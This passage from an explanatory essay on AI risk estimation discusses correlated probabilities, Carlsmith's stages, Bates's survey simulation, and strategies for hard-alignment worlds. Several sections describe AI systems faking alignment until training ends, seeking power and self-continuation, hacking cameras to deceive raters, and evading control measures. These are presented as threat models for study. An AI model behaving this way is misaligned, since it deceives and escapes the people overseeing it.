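| Agenda X | 7.1 points | −5.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Agenda Y | 0.7 points | +1.7 points | 2.4 points |

X works where there is little risk to remove, so the covariance between the risk and the fraction X removes is negative. If an agenda removed the same fraction of the risk in every world, the covariance would be zero and the funder's shortcut would give the right answer.

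The same formula accounts for the gap between 12% and 19%. If R and L stand instead for the chances of takeover capability and misalignment in each world, the covariance is 6.75 percentage points, which is the amount that multiplying the averages leaves out. A funder who put the total risk at 12% would undervalue X and Y in the same proportion. This might lead to spending too little on AI safety as a whole, but unlike averaging the effects of X and Y, it wouldn't change which agenda looked better.

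### Carlsmith's six stages

Published estimates of AI risk often multiply more than two probabilities. One of the best known is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the report whose reviewers gave the correlated answers described earlier. Its six stages are roughly these:

1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.
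2. People have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

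In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages, and got about 5%. When he tried low and high values for the stages, the result ranged from 0.1% to 40%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing which stages had changed. A change to stage five may explain part of the increase. Carlsmith wrote to Soares that he was thinking of revising that figure because AI doing a trillion dollars of damage and AI taking over completely might be more correlated than he had assumed.

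Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the usual mistake in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. This can make almost anything look unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2%. But a candidate popular enough to get through the first few stages was likely to get through the rest, and Trump won the nomination.

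In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares makes the same criticism of the report. He argues that people like to look reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%, and the answer then depends mainly on the number of steps. At 50% each, six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5%, which he reached with both a six-stage and a three-stage version, lies between the two.

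Soares thinks the later probabilities should usually be much higher than people estimate. If the world has passed through two surprising stages, some underlying cause probably makes the remaining stages likely too. In the invented example, this cause is that the world is hard. Someone who properly conditioned each step on the earlier ones could split the event into more steps without lowering the overall probability, because the extra steps would have probabilities close to 100%.

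He tested himself and found that he hadn't fully corrected for the problem either. His estimates for the three-stage version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, while his quick estimates for the six-stage version gave 69%. Both versions describe much the same catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster would have given about the same answer for each.

Soares argues that multiplying estimates for each step can make either survival or catastrophe look unlikely, depending on which outcome is divided into steps. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if there are at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which seem cautious, and conclude that survival has a 22.5% chance. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers. A person who accepted both this estimate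 and a 5% chance of catastrophe would leave 72.5% of the probability unaccounted for.

Carlsmith replies that some claims are true only if several things happen. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is tiny, and it would be wrong to refuse to multiply just to avoid that conclusion. The skill lies in choosing the right steps. If a hidden factor affects several steps, it should become a step of its own. In Trump's case, a forecaster should first ask whether he is an unusually effective campaigner, and then estimate his chances both if he is and if he isn't. The invented example does this by separating hard worlds from easy ones.

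Carlsmith also objects that humanity might survive even if one of the survival argument's three conditions fails, for example if incompetent researchers face an easy problem. The same objection applies to his own report, since a catastrophe could happen without all six stages. He doubts that such exceptions account for more than half of the risk, but even half would double his estimate.

The two men also disagree about how much the stages share causes. Carlsmith's main candidates for a common factor are a fast or concentrated jump in AI capability, a generally incompetent civilisation, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. He thinks the difficulty of alignment has little to do, in reality, with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well people respond. They may be connected only because evidence for one part of Yudkowsky's view makes the rest more credible. This kind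 of connection also affects the probability calculation, because people who don't know whether a theory is right are uncertain about everything it predicts.

Even so, shared causes probably explain only part of the gap between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith says he is more optimistic than Soares about alignment, timelines, the speed of progress and society's ability to correct mistakes, and that these differences add up. The differences would remain even if both men correctly conditioned each estimate on the earlier ones.

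### Multiplying with the right conditions

Multiplying stages is valid if each probability takes the earlier stages fully into account. The chain rule of probability holds whether or not the stages are correlated:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Carlsmith's report multiplies conditional probabilities, so correlations between the steps don't by themselves show that its answer is wrong. A critic has to argue that he underestimated particular ones. Dividing a question into steps can even correct people's tendency to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event when they picture it all at once.

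Conditioning is difficult because it takes imagination. To estimate stage five, a forecaster has to picture a world where AI systems have already acted in ways people didn't intend and done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, alignment has proved hard, companies have released the systems anyway, and tests have failed to stop them. This suggests humanity would be less able to contain such systems than in an average world.

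But the damage might also alarm people into acting. Carlsmith thinks that if an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, this could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares doubts that there would be such a warning, because few AIs could do that much damage without being able to kill everyone. He also doubts that society would use the warning well. He says COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he expected that governments still wouldn't stop research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

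*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives reasons to be cautious about relying on warnings. Penalising an AI for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so visible misbehaviour could decline while the underlying problem remained. Some companies or governments might also accept a risk that others wouldn't.

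Conditioning on the earlier stages could raise or lower the probability of stage five. The multiple-stage fallacy is a reason to check whether a forecaster has thought about connections between stages, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be.

### Drawing the stages at random

Bates, a health economist, used Carlsmith's stages to reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The paper was an entry in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund, to test its own views about AI. It reports a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and claims that the risk in the world we live in is more likely than not below 3%.

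Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's stages with some changes. They assumed that AGI had been invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately ordered an AI to cause. The simulation then worked as follows:

1. For each of the six stages, pick one respondent's answer at random, independently of the choices for the other stages.
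2. Multiply the six answers to get one possible value for the risk.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and look at how the values are spread.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no aliens. Suppose God tossed a coin and created either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but an empty sky wouldn't be surprising, because it had a 50% chance. Similarly, the risk can be very low in most worlds without the average showing it.

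Low answers have a large effect in Bates's simulation because high ones can't make up for them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that product unchanged. About half of the simulated values were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher.

This picture of concentrated risk is useful, and it is consistent with a high overall estimate. In the invented example, there is a 75% chance that the risk is only 4%, so someone could truthfully say that we probably live in a low-risk world, even though the overall risk is 19%. Bates similarly notes that anyone who learned they weren't in a low-risk world should become much more worried. The essay's main advice to funders is to find out which kind of world this is.

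The 1.6% headline is harder to defend. It is the geometric mean of 5,000 odds, p/(1−p), which is the 5,000th root of their product. Bates prefers this to an ordinary average because it distinguishes between 99% and 99.99%. An ordinary average treats these as almost the same, although the second leaves a hundredth as much room for doubt.

Forecasters often combine opinions by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which can work well when people with similar evidence are judging the same question. But this gives the wrong answer when the numbers are the risks in different possible worlds, because the overall risk is then the arithmetic mean of those risks, weighted by each world's probability. In the invented example, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of just under 10%, about half the true figure.

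The same problem appears in Bates's results. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone bring the total risk to at least 2.5%, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary average of the 5,000 values is about 9.7%.

Bates contrasts the 1.6% with 18.7%, which comes from averaging the answers for each stage, also with the geometric mean of odds, and then multiplying. This more than tenfold gap depends on the choice of average, so it doesn't show that ignoring uncertainty exaggerates the risk. With ordinary averages, multiplying the stages gives about 9.7%, the same as the average of the simulations. The two must match when the draws are independent, because the average of a product is then the product of the averages, so taking uncertainty into account shows how unevenly the risk is spread but doesn't lower the total.

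### What independent draws leave out

Because the simulation draws each stage separately, it can combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next. Suppose four people answered a survey about the invented example. One thinks the world is hard and gives each property an 80% chance, while the other three think it is easy and give each a 20% chance. Drawing the answers separately produces an average risk of 12%, instead of the correct 19% that comes from keeping each person's answers together.

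In reply to readers who raised this objection, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then averaged the results. The ordinary average rose from about 9.7% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. The comparison isn't exact because a few people had skipped questions, but it suggests that treating the questions separately had lowered the ordinary average by nearly half.

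As with Carlsmith's reviewers, the correlation could come from general pessimism or from a real connection between the stages. Mixing people's answers may remove a bias if the cause is pessimism, but it discards information if the stages are connected. Bates accepts that correlation is the biggest threat to the method, but found most of it in the answers about whether alignment is hard, and thought the general pattern would hold.

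Respondents also estimated the total risk directly. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the direct estimates average 23.2% and the multiplied stages average 18.7%. Among self-described experts, the averages are 39.1% and 29.6%. People gave lower answers when they went step by step, as the multiple-stage fallacy would predict, though the difference is modest. Almost everyone's direct estimate was above the headline figure of 1.6%, so that figure is a poor summary of what the group believed.

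A few very low answers also lower the geometric mean a lot. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the mean rose to about 7%.

A deeper problem is that the simulation treats survey answers as the risks in different worlds, when the answers may vary much more or much less than the risks in the worlds respondents have in mind. Two respondents may both answer 50%, one because everything depends on an event that really is like a coin toss, and the other because they think the risk is either 1% or 99% and can't tell which. The simulation treats these answers identically, although the second respondent believes in a much sharper division between easy and hard worlds.

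All these results also depend on Carlsmith's six stages being the right ones. If there are several separate routes to catastrophe, a model with a single route will miss some of the risk. The number of AIs also matters, because containing one doesn't mean people will contain the next. One reader suggested building several models and taking a weighted average of their results. Bates agreed that the model's structure was a serious source of uncertainty, but wasn't sure that a better model would give a higher risk for this particular kind of catastrophe. Bates added that critics who thought there were many routes should publish their own models.

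As a check, Bates reduced the model from six stages to four by merging those that might be inseparable. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. This suggests that the result didn't depend much on the number of stages, though all the versions describe a single route.

### When one defence depends on another

The same issue arises when the stages are defences instead of steps towards a disaster. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity has four ways to survive:

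- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

In safety engineers' Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If there are four defences, and each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

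Grossi accepts the formula but thinks 50% is too high for the last defence. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. But by the time oversight matters, alignment has already failed. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on aligned AI, oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, and the risk of disaster rises to 9.4%. This is an increase of a half, though Grossi describes it as about a third. If another group of methods depends on a successful ban, which has also failed by then, the risk rises to 10.4%.

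These figures depend on the assumption that each group of methods deserves equal weight when nothing is known about them, which Grossi notes is controversial. Cappelen and his colleagues could also reply that their probabilities already allow for the failure of the earlier defences. Even so, the calculation shows that someone can use the chain rule correctly and still choose a number that ignores the connection between two defences.

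Trying one defence can also weaken another. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads governments to impose a ban and cut funding for AI research. The ban eventually fails because AI systems continue to improve themselves, and by then the people who should be overseeing them are using outdated methods. He sees a parallel in nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. A model with fixed probabilities can't represent this connection, which depends on what people decide to do.

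Grossi is also doubtful about adding a category for unknown ways to survive. Giving this category a 50% chance of success would halve the original risk to about 3.1%. If it contained four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be about 0.4%. The evidence doesn't show how many there are, so he thinks it may not be possible to give a sensible single figure for the risk, or even a range. The same worry applies to unknown routes to catastrophe, which would raise the estimate.

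### When any one disaster is enough

Correlation raises the total risk when several things all have to go wrong. It lowers the risk when any one of them would be enough. For two disasters, A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The chance that at least one of two risks occurs is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both occur, so it is lower when they happen together more often. When each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 20% if they never coincide, 19% if they are independent, and 10% if they always coincide. An appendix to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, covers the surprising effects of combining risks, including how much the total depends on whether they occur together.

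Correlation also affects the value of preventing a disaster. If the two disasters are independent, preventing one reduces the total risk from 19% to 10%. If they always coincide and either alone would destroy humanity, preventing only one achieves nothing, because the other still happens in every world where the first would have.

In the invented example, the chance that AI has at least one of the two dangerous properties is 51%, compared with 58% if the properties were independent. The correlation might therefore be mildly reassuring to someone worried about every kind of harm from AI, including misuse of obedient systems and sabotage by weak ones, but it should alarm someone worried about takeover, which requires both properties.

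The same reasoning applies when there are several AI developers. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of producing a misaligned AI. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one company produces one. If a shared training method makes them all succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%, but when the method fails, no company has an aligned system to help with defence. A shared method is therefore safer if a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, and may be more dangerous if a catastrophe happens only when all the companies fail.

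Correlation can also make survival more likely. If humanity did need all three of the conditions that Soares lists, the 22.5% chance of survival would be right only if the conditions were independent. If they tended to occur together, perhaps because more time to prepare also gave researchers time to become more careful, the chance could be as high as 50%, the probability of the least likely condition.

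## Why aim at the worlds where most of the risk lies?

If most of the risk lies in hard worlds, as in the invented example, safety work aimed at other worlds can remove only a little of the total risk. Some alignment researchers conclude that extra safety work should target hard worlds.

### The argument from ordinary methods

In most technical fields, engineers build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) bases a strategy for AI safety on asking where this process would break down. The argument has four steps:

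1. If ordinary trial and error is enough to align AI, companies will probably carry it out whether or not anyone does extra safety research, and humanity will probably survive.
2. Most of the risk therefore lies in worlds where trial and error fails.
3. Extra research can lower the total risk only where there is risk to remove.
4. People who want to lower the risk should therefore design most of their work for worlds where trial and error fails.

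These worlds partly overlap with hard worlds. Trial and error can also fail on a weak AI, but people usually survive the result, whereas an unnoticed fault in an AI capable of takeover could be fatal. Organisations have always given employees reasons to hide problems, and Wentworth thinks humanity has survived this only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

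Soares made a related complaint in 2022. He went through the research proposals of the time to explain why he thought the field was neglecting what he saw as the central difficulty, the sharp left turn.

### What trial and error needs

Trial and error works if people can survive failures, notice them, and test a system under conditions where it behaves as it will in real use. A highly capable, misaligned AI could undermine all three conditions.

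A commenter on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* described the first problem as a limit on the number of attempts. If AI becomes takeover-capable in a sudden jump, developers get no practice. Gradual progress gives them more attempts, but competition still limits their time. The problem also keeps changing as AI improves, so a lesson from one model may not apply to the next.

Failures can also be hard to see. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others, and customers are worse off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI, has the same flaw. People rate an AI's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook.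 Training can do this even if the AI is too weak to deceive anyone on purpose.

Sometimes people don't know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, but nobody asks whether it could easily become a bomb. A second AI could suggest better questions, but people would still have to judge its answers. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder couldn't easily tell a true warning about an explosive powder from a false one. Other harms appear too slowly for a laboratory test. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to people's brains took decades to become clear.

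Testing is also less reliable if an AI behaves differently when the stakes are real. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger accepts that models already fake good behaviour but points out that they do it badly. They often write their bad intentions in their notes, and researchers can expose them with invented scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide misalignment better. A weak model can only imitate a superintelligence poorly, so training favours cruder characters, such as the blackmailing machines of fiction. A stronger model could play a misaligned superintelligence convincingly, and training might then favour that character instead.

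Hubinger worries most about training AIs on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any such task, so training would reward an AI for seeking them. If the AI developed long-term goals of its own, it would have a reason to behave well until training was over, so that nobody changed those goals. This good behaviour would earn the same reward as real alignment, so training would not correct the goals. Around the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that this would become a catastrophic problem. In late 2025 it was still his greatest concern, because developers had done too little of this training to find out whether it would.

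He has become less worried about a different danger, that a model trained only to predict text would turn out misaligned. He lowered his estimate of the chance of a catastrophic problem of this kind from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models had grown much larger without it appearing. So good results do reassure him when they are evidence about the danger in question.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thinks the existing evidence is more reassuring than that. Today's AIs show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation, and they think reinforcement learning selects too weakly for bad goals to overcome a benign starting point. This argument depends on how much developers use reinforcement learning, and Greenblatt expects them to use it more.

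Many everyday safeguards, such as isolated test environments, human reviewers and off switches, depend on the AI being unable to outwit the people who use them.

### Research meant for hard worlds

Hubinger recommends several kinds of work that might still help when people can no longer judge an AI by its behaviour. Each depends on an assumption that could be false.

| Work | How it might help | What has to be true |
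|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Researchers look for misalignment in an AI's internal workings | More capable AIs don't get better at hiding their thoughts |
| Model organisms | Researchers make a misaligned model on purpose and practise detecting and fixing it | The artificial fault resembles faults that arise naturally |
| Scalable oversight | AI assistants help people judge work they can't check alone | The assistants are honest, or people can tell when they aren't |
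| Science of generalisation | Researchers predict from an AI's training how it will behave in new situations | Patterns from cases people can check also hold in cases they can't |
| Character training | Developers give an AI good values that resist later pressure | Good values stay stable through the rest of training |
| Control | Restrictions stop a misaligned AI from sabotaging research | The AI isn't yet capable enough to get round them |
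| Automated alignment research | AIs solve the hardest problems | Developers can trust the AIs before those problems are solved |

The assumptions may also fail together. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), divides most current work into three groups. The first group adjusts training so that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Its methods could all fail if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the training details. The second tries to block malicious behaviour, but this stops working once people can't recognise such behaviour even when an adviser points it out. The third tries to detect misalignment, but it might succeed and still leave developers without a remedy.

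Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Methods of the same type depend on the same facts, so funding twenty projects of one type may give little more protection than funding five.

### Christiano's worst-case method

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes a way to look for methods that don't depend on favourable facts. He wants a training algorithm that can compete commercially and that won't produce an AI which strategically deceives people and resists correction. He calls that outcome "egregious misalignment". The search works like this:

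1. Propose an algorithm.
2. Try to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or costs too much to compete.
3. Add detail to the story, to see whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world.
4. If the story survives, change the algorithm or find another.
5. If there is no such story, make the algorithm more precise and look again. Once it is fully precise and still has no failure story, build it and test it.

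In the first of Christiano's three examples, an AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans that rate well. If the AI understands the world better than the raters, it could quietly gain influence, hack the cameras and show people pleasing but false footage.

The raters could still miss the hacking even if they had AI assistants to point out what they overlooked. The first AI may have learned about events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, through a search too large to split into pieces for the assistants.

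A third proposal is to search for models of the world that people can understand, instead of accepting whatever model predicts best. In Christiano's failure story, an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms and never connects them to the things people care about. His first version contradicted itself, because a computer can't fully simulate a world that contains it. A more realistic version, in which the AI uses unfamiliar concepts instead of atoms, seemed possible, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

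In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story. If the search failed, he thought it would probably still turn up simple cases where misalignment seemed unavoidable, which would show where the difficulty lies.

The test's obvious weakness is that researchers may not think of a failure story even when one exists. Christiano did not expect a proof of safety, and he thought practical work would eventually take far more effort than theory. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, so he wanted experiments to continue alongside his own work.

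Christiano later left ARC to work on AI safety for the US government, then returned to run ARC in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit that September. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* still classes ARC's target as the worst case, though the research has changed. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations, which account for a neural network's behaviour by analysing its calculations instead of running it many times and recording the results. Such an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Developers could then also train the model on how it is predicted to behave outside training.

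The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, which he thinks is less likely than not. If the second holds, the kind of automated search that trains a network could also explain it.

In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. His earlier estimate of 25–50% isn't directly comparable, because it was for an algorithm that looked sound on paper, with no deadline. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce risk by a couple of per cent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that if the technical bet is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out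 within 6 to 12 months.

ARC has made progress but is far from its goal. One of its researchers called 2025 the fastest period of conceptual and theoretical progress since at least 2022, and ARC has methods that can match sampling on some mathematical estimation problems. But Christiano says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that scheming contributes nothing to a model's performance in training, so an explanation of that performance might leave out the scheming. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the answers to most such questions were much clearer than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting.

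### Will companies fix the easy problems?

The argument for aiming at hard worlds assumes that companies will apply ordinary methods well enough wherever those methods can work. Wentworth thinks this happens without help from alignment researchers, because customers complain, testers look for faults, and engineers train the faults away. OpenAI's success in making Astra better behaved than Sol on most tests is consistent with this.

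Customers mostly reward companies for fixing visible faults, and competition rewards speed. A company might know how to align its next model and still release it too early because a rival was close behind. Even a fault that would take only a few more weeks to fix could be fatal if the model was powerful enough to stop its developers from fixing it.

Some of the 2026 incidents involved no deep scientific problem. Anthropic's model reached real systems because a partner had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* complained that companies supervise their best models so poorly that they take weeks to notice attacks on outside firms. If companies neglect simple precautions now, they may also neglect them when the stakes are higher.

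Moderate carelessness wouldn't overturn the argument in the invented example. If it raised the chance of misalignment in easy worlds from 20% to 40%, those worlds would account for 6 points of risk instead of 3, and the hard worlds would still account for 73% of the total.

The assumption is more doubtful in worlds where AI becomes very powerful and developers could align it only by taking care. Christiano thinks there is a "very good chance" that existing methods don't fundamentally break down but that developers apply them too poorly. He considers an AI takeover about as likely as the methods breaking down, which he says is partly a coincidence. But he thinks humanity has a good chance of finding another approach if they do. So in his view, a substantial part of the risk must lie in worlds where existing methods could have worked.

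He accepts that this is one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. Developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now, and he thinks technical people should normally try to reduce the risk in those worlds. Hubinger doesn't expect developers to fail at the easy end of the range, so he has a stronger reason to concentrate on hard worlds.

### Worlds where a little more might be enough

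Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth had sorted worlds into only two groups, those where trial and error works and those where it fails. Ngo sees a range of possibilities, with a threshold that safety efforts must reach for humanity to survive. RLHF both fixes problems and hides them, but on balance it could bring developers closer to the threshold. It might be enough in some worlds only because researchers had studied it in advance, and in others it might fail early enough for them to develop something better.

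Wentworth replied that these borderline worlds are too rare to matter. Companies will go through many rounds of testing and repair anyway, and he thinks it would be a strange accident if those weren't enough but a few more were. He puts nearly all the probability on worlds where trial and error fails. Ngo answered that work on the borderline worlds might still do the most good, even if they made up only 5% of the total. Wentworth doubts this because he distrusts any plan to do slightly more of what people already do a lot of. He thinks the problems that remain are usually ones the existing approach handles badly.

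*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) questions whether trial and error is certain to fail with a fairly powerful AI. The author imagines an AI called Yunna that works like a thousand very clever people. Yunna mostly accepts correction, her reasoning is readable, and her developers take extreme precautions. They then test and adjust her to try to make her accept correction fully.

The author estimates a 25% chance that a sudden jump in capability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal does. Treating these as independent gives a chance of success of:

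0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

The author offers these figures only tentatively and would still consider the project reckless. The three dangers may also share causes. If they tended to occur in the same worlds, the chance of avoiding all three could be as high as 30%, with the same estimate for each danger.

Wentworth replied that training would reward Yunna for appearing to examine her own thoughts for problems, not for doing so. Faking the search might be easier than doing it. The author compared the problem to testing whether a student understands algebra. A student might get a single right answer by cheating, but harder questions and closer supervision can make it more likely that the student understands. Wentworth thinks this confidence is usually misplaced, because people often misunderstand how what they can measure relates to what they care about.

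If he is right, more testing could make developers more confident without making anyone safer. But if trial and error has even an 11% chance of working in these conditions, improving it could save some hard worlds.

### If nothing can be done about the risk

Even if most of the risk lies in hard worlds, a funder has no reason to choose agenda Y over agenda X unless research can reduce that risk. The possibility that it can't is a particular worry for Wentworth's argument, because engineers make most of their progress by trial and error, and he directs effort to the worlds where trial and error fails.

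Some research avoids this difficulty by making trial and error possible again. Hubinger values interpretability partly because it could show researchers whether a change to training had worked, even after the AI had learned to behave perfectly in tests. To create model organisms, researchers deliberately make a model misaligned, so they know what they are looking for. Transformer quotes Hubinger describing this work as "a testing ground for iteration".

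Carlsmith doubts that extra effort is best spent on safety in the worst case. This is a reason not to insist on a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't count against work on hard worlds, which he supports. A method that works in most hard worlds may be worth having even if it fails in the worst one imaginable.

Studying worst cases can also help researchers test their methods, even if nobody expects those cases to happen. Christiano used the example of an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, though he never predicted one, because it is often quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He also doubts that a method that fails on simple kinds of reasoning would succeed on complicated ones. A method that survives these tests has a good chance of working even if future AI is very different from what researchers expect. The drawback is that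 researchers may reject methods that would have worked in the real world.

This argument defends how some researchers work, but it doesn't show that most should work this way. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he used to put too little weight on scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods. He now thinks scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" going to the most promising new methods in case the existing ones stop working.

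## How much does the same effort achieve in easy, middling and hard worlds?

Safety work tends to matter most in worlds where the outcome is in doubt. It changes little where humanity would almost certainly survive without it or almost certainly fail even with it. Whether hard worlds deserve priority therefore depends on how hard they are, and a standard curve from statistics gives a rough way to work this out.

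### The logistic success curve

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors. A step that doubles the odds raises a probability from 1% to 2%, from 39% to 56%, or from 98% to 99%. The curve of probability against log-odds is therefore S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

If x stands for the log-odds, using natural logarithms, the curve and its slope are:

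p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

dp/dx = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at a risk of 50%, 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. So work that lowers the log-odds by 0.1 would reduce a 50% risk by about 2.5 percentage points, a 95% risk by about half a point, and a 99% risk by about a tenth of a point.

The name "logistic success curve" comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An investor asks a security expert to advise a start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the start-up isn't worried that anyone might trick the drones into giving away money. The investor argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds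 against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. Helping a project with a 15% chance would make more sense, since the same fivefold improvement would raise its chance to 47%.

### Where the balance tips

In the invented example, hard worlds have a 25% probability and a 64% risk of catastrophe, while easy worlds have a 75% probability and a 4% risk. Suppose a unit of effort shifts the log-odds by the same small amount in both. Its value in each kind of world is proportional to the probability of that kind times the slope of the curve there:

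Hard worlds: 0.25 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.058

Easy worlds: 0.75 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.029

Hard worlds therefore account for two thirds of the value of extra effort. That is less than their 84% share of the risk but much more than their share of the probability.

If the hard worlds were even harder, they would account for slightly more of the total risk, but effort would achieve less in them. In the table below, only the risk in hard worlds changes.

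| Invented example: risk in hard worlds | Hard worlds' share of total risk | Hard worlds' share of the value of extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 68% |
| 64% | 84% | 67% |
| 80% | 87% | 58% |
| 87% | 88% | 50% |
| 95% | 89% | 29% |
| 99% | 89% | 8% |

The ranking reverses once the risk of catastrophe in hard worlds passes about 87%. Easy worlds then deserve more of the effort, even though they hold only about a tenth of the risk. So if catastrophe in hard worlds is nearly certain, say 99% likely, the fact that most of the risk is there isn't enough to justify giving them priority.

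The 87% figure depends on the example's other assumptions. If hard and easy worlds were equally likely, hard worlds would take priority until their risk passed 96%. If hard worlds were less than about 13% likely, they would never take priority, because even at a 50% risk, where the curve is steepest, effort on them would be worth less than effort on easy worlds.

The curve also gives some support to Ngo's suggestion that work on borderline worlds might do the most good even if they made up only 5% of the total. At a 50% risk, those worlds would have a value of 0.0125, which is five times that of the hard worlds at a 99% risk but less than half that of the easy worlds.

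*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post about choosing which problems to work on, gives an example of how large stakes can mislead. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two puzzles to put in a box. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it within an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. An hour's work on the box is worth less than $1 on average, because the $1,000 prize is available only when the puzzle is very unlikely to be solved.

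### Would the shift be the same everywhere?

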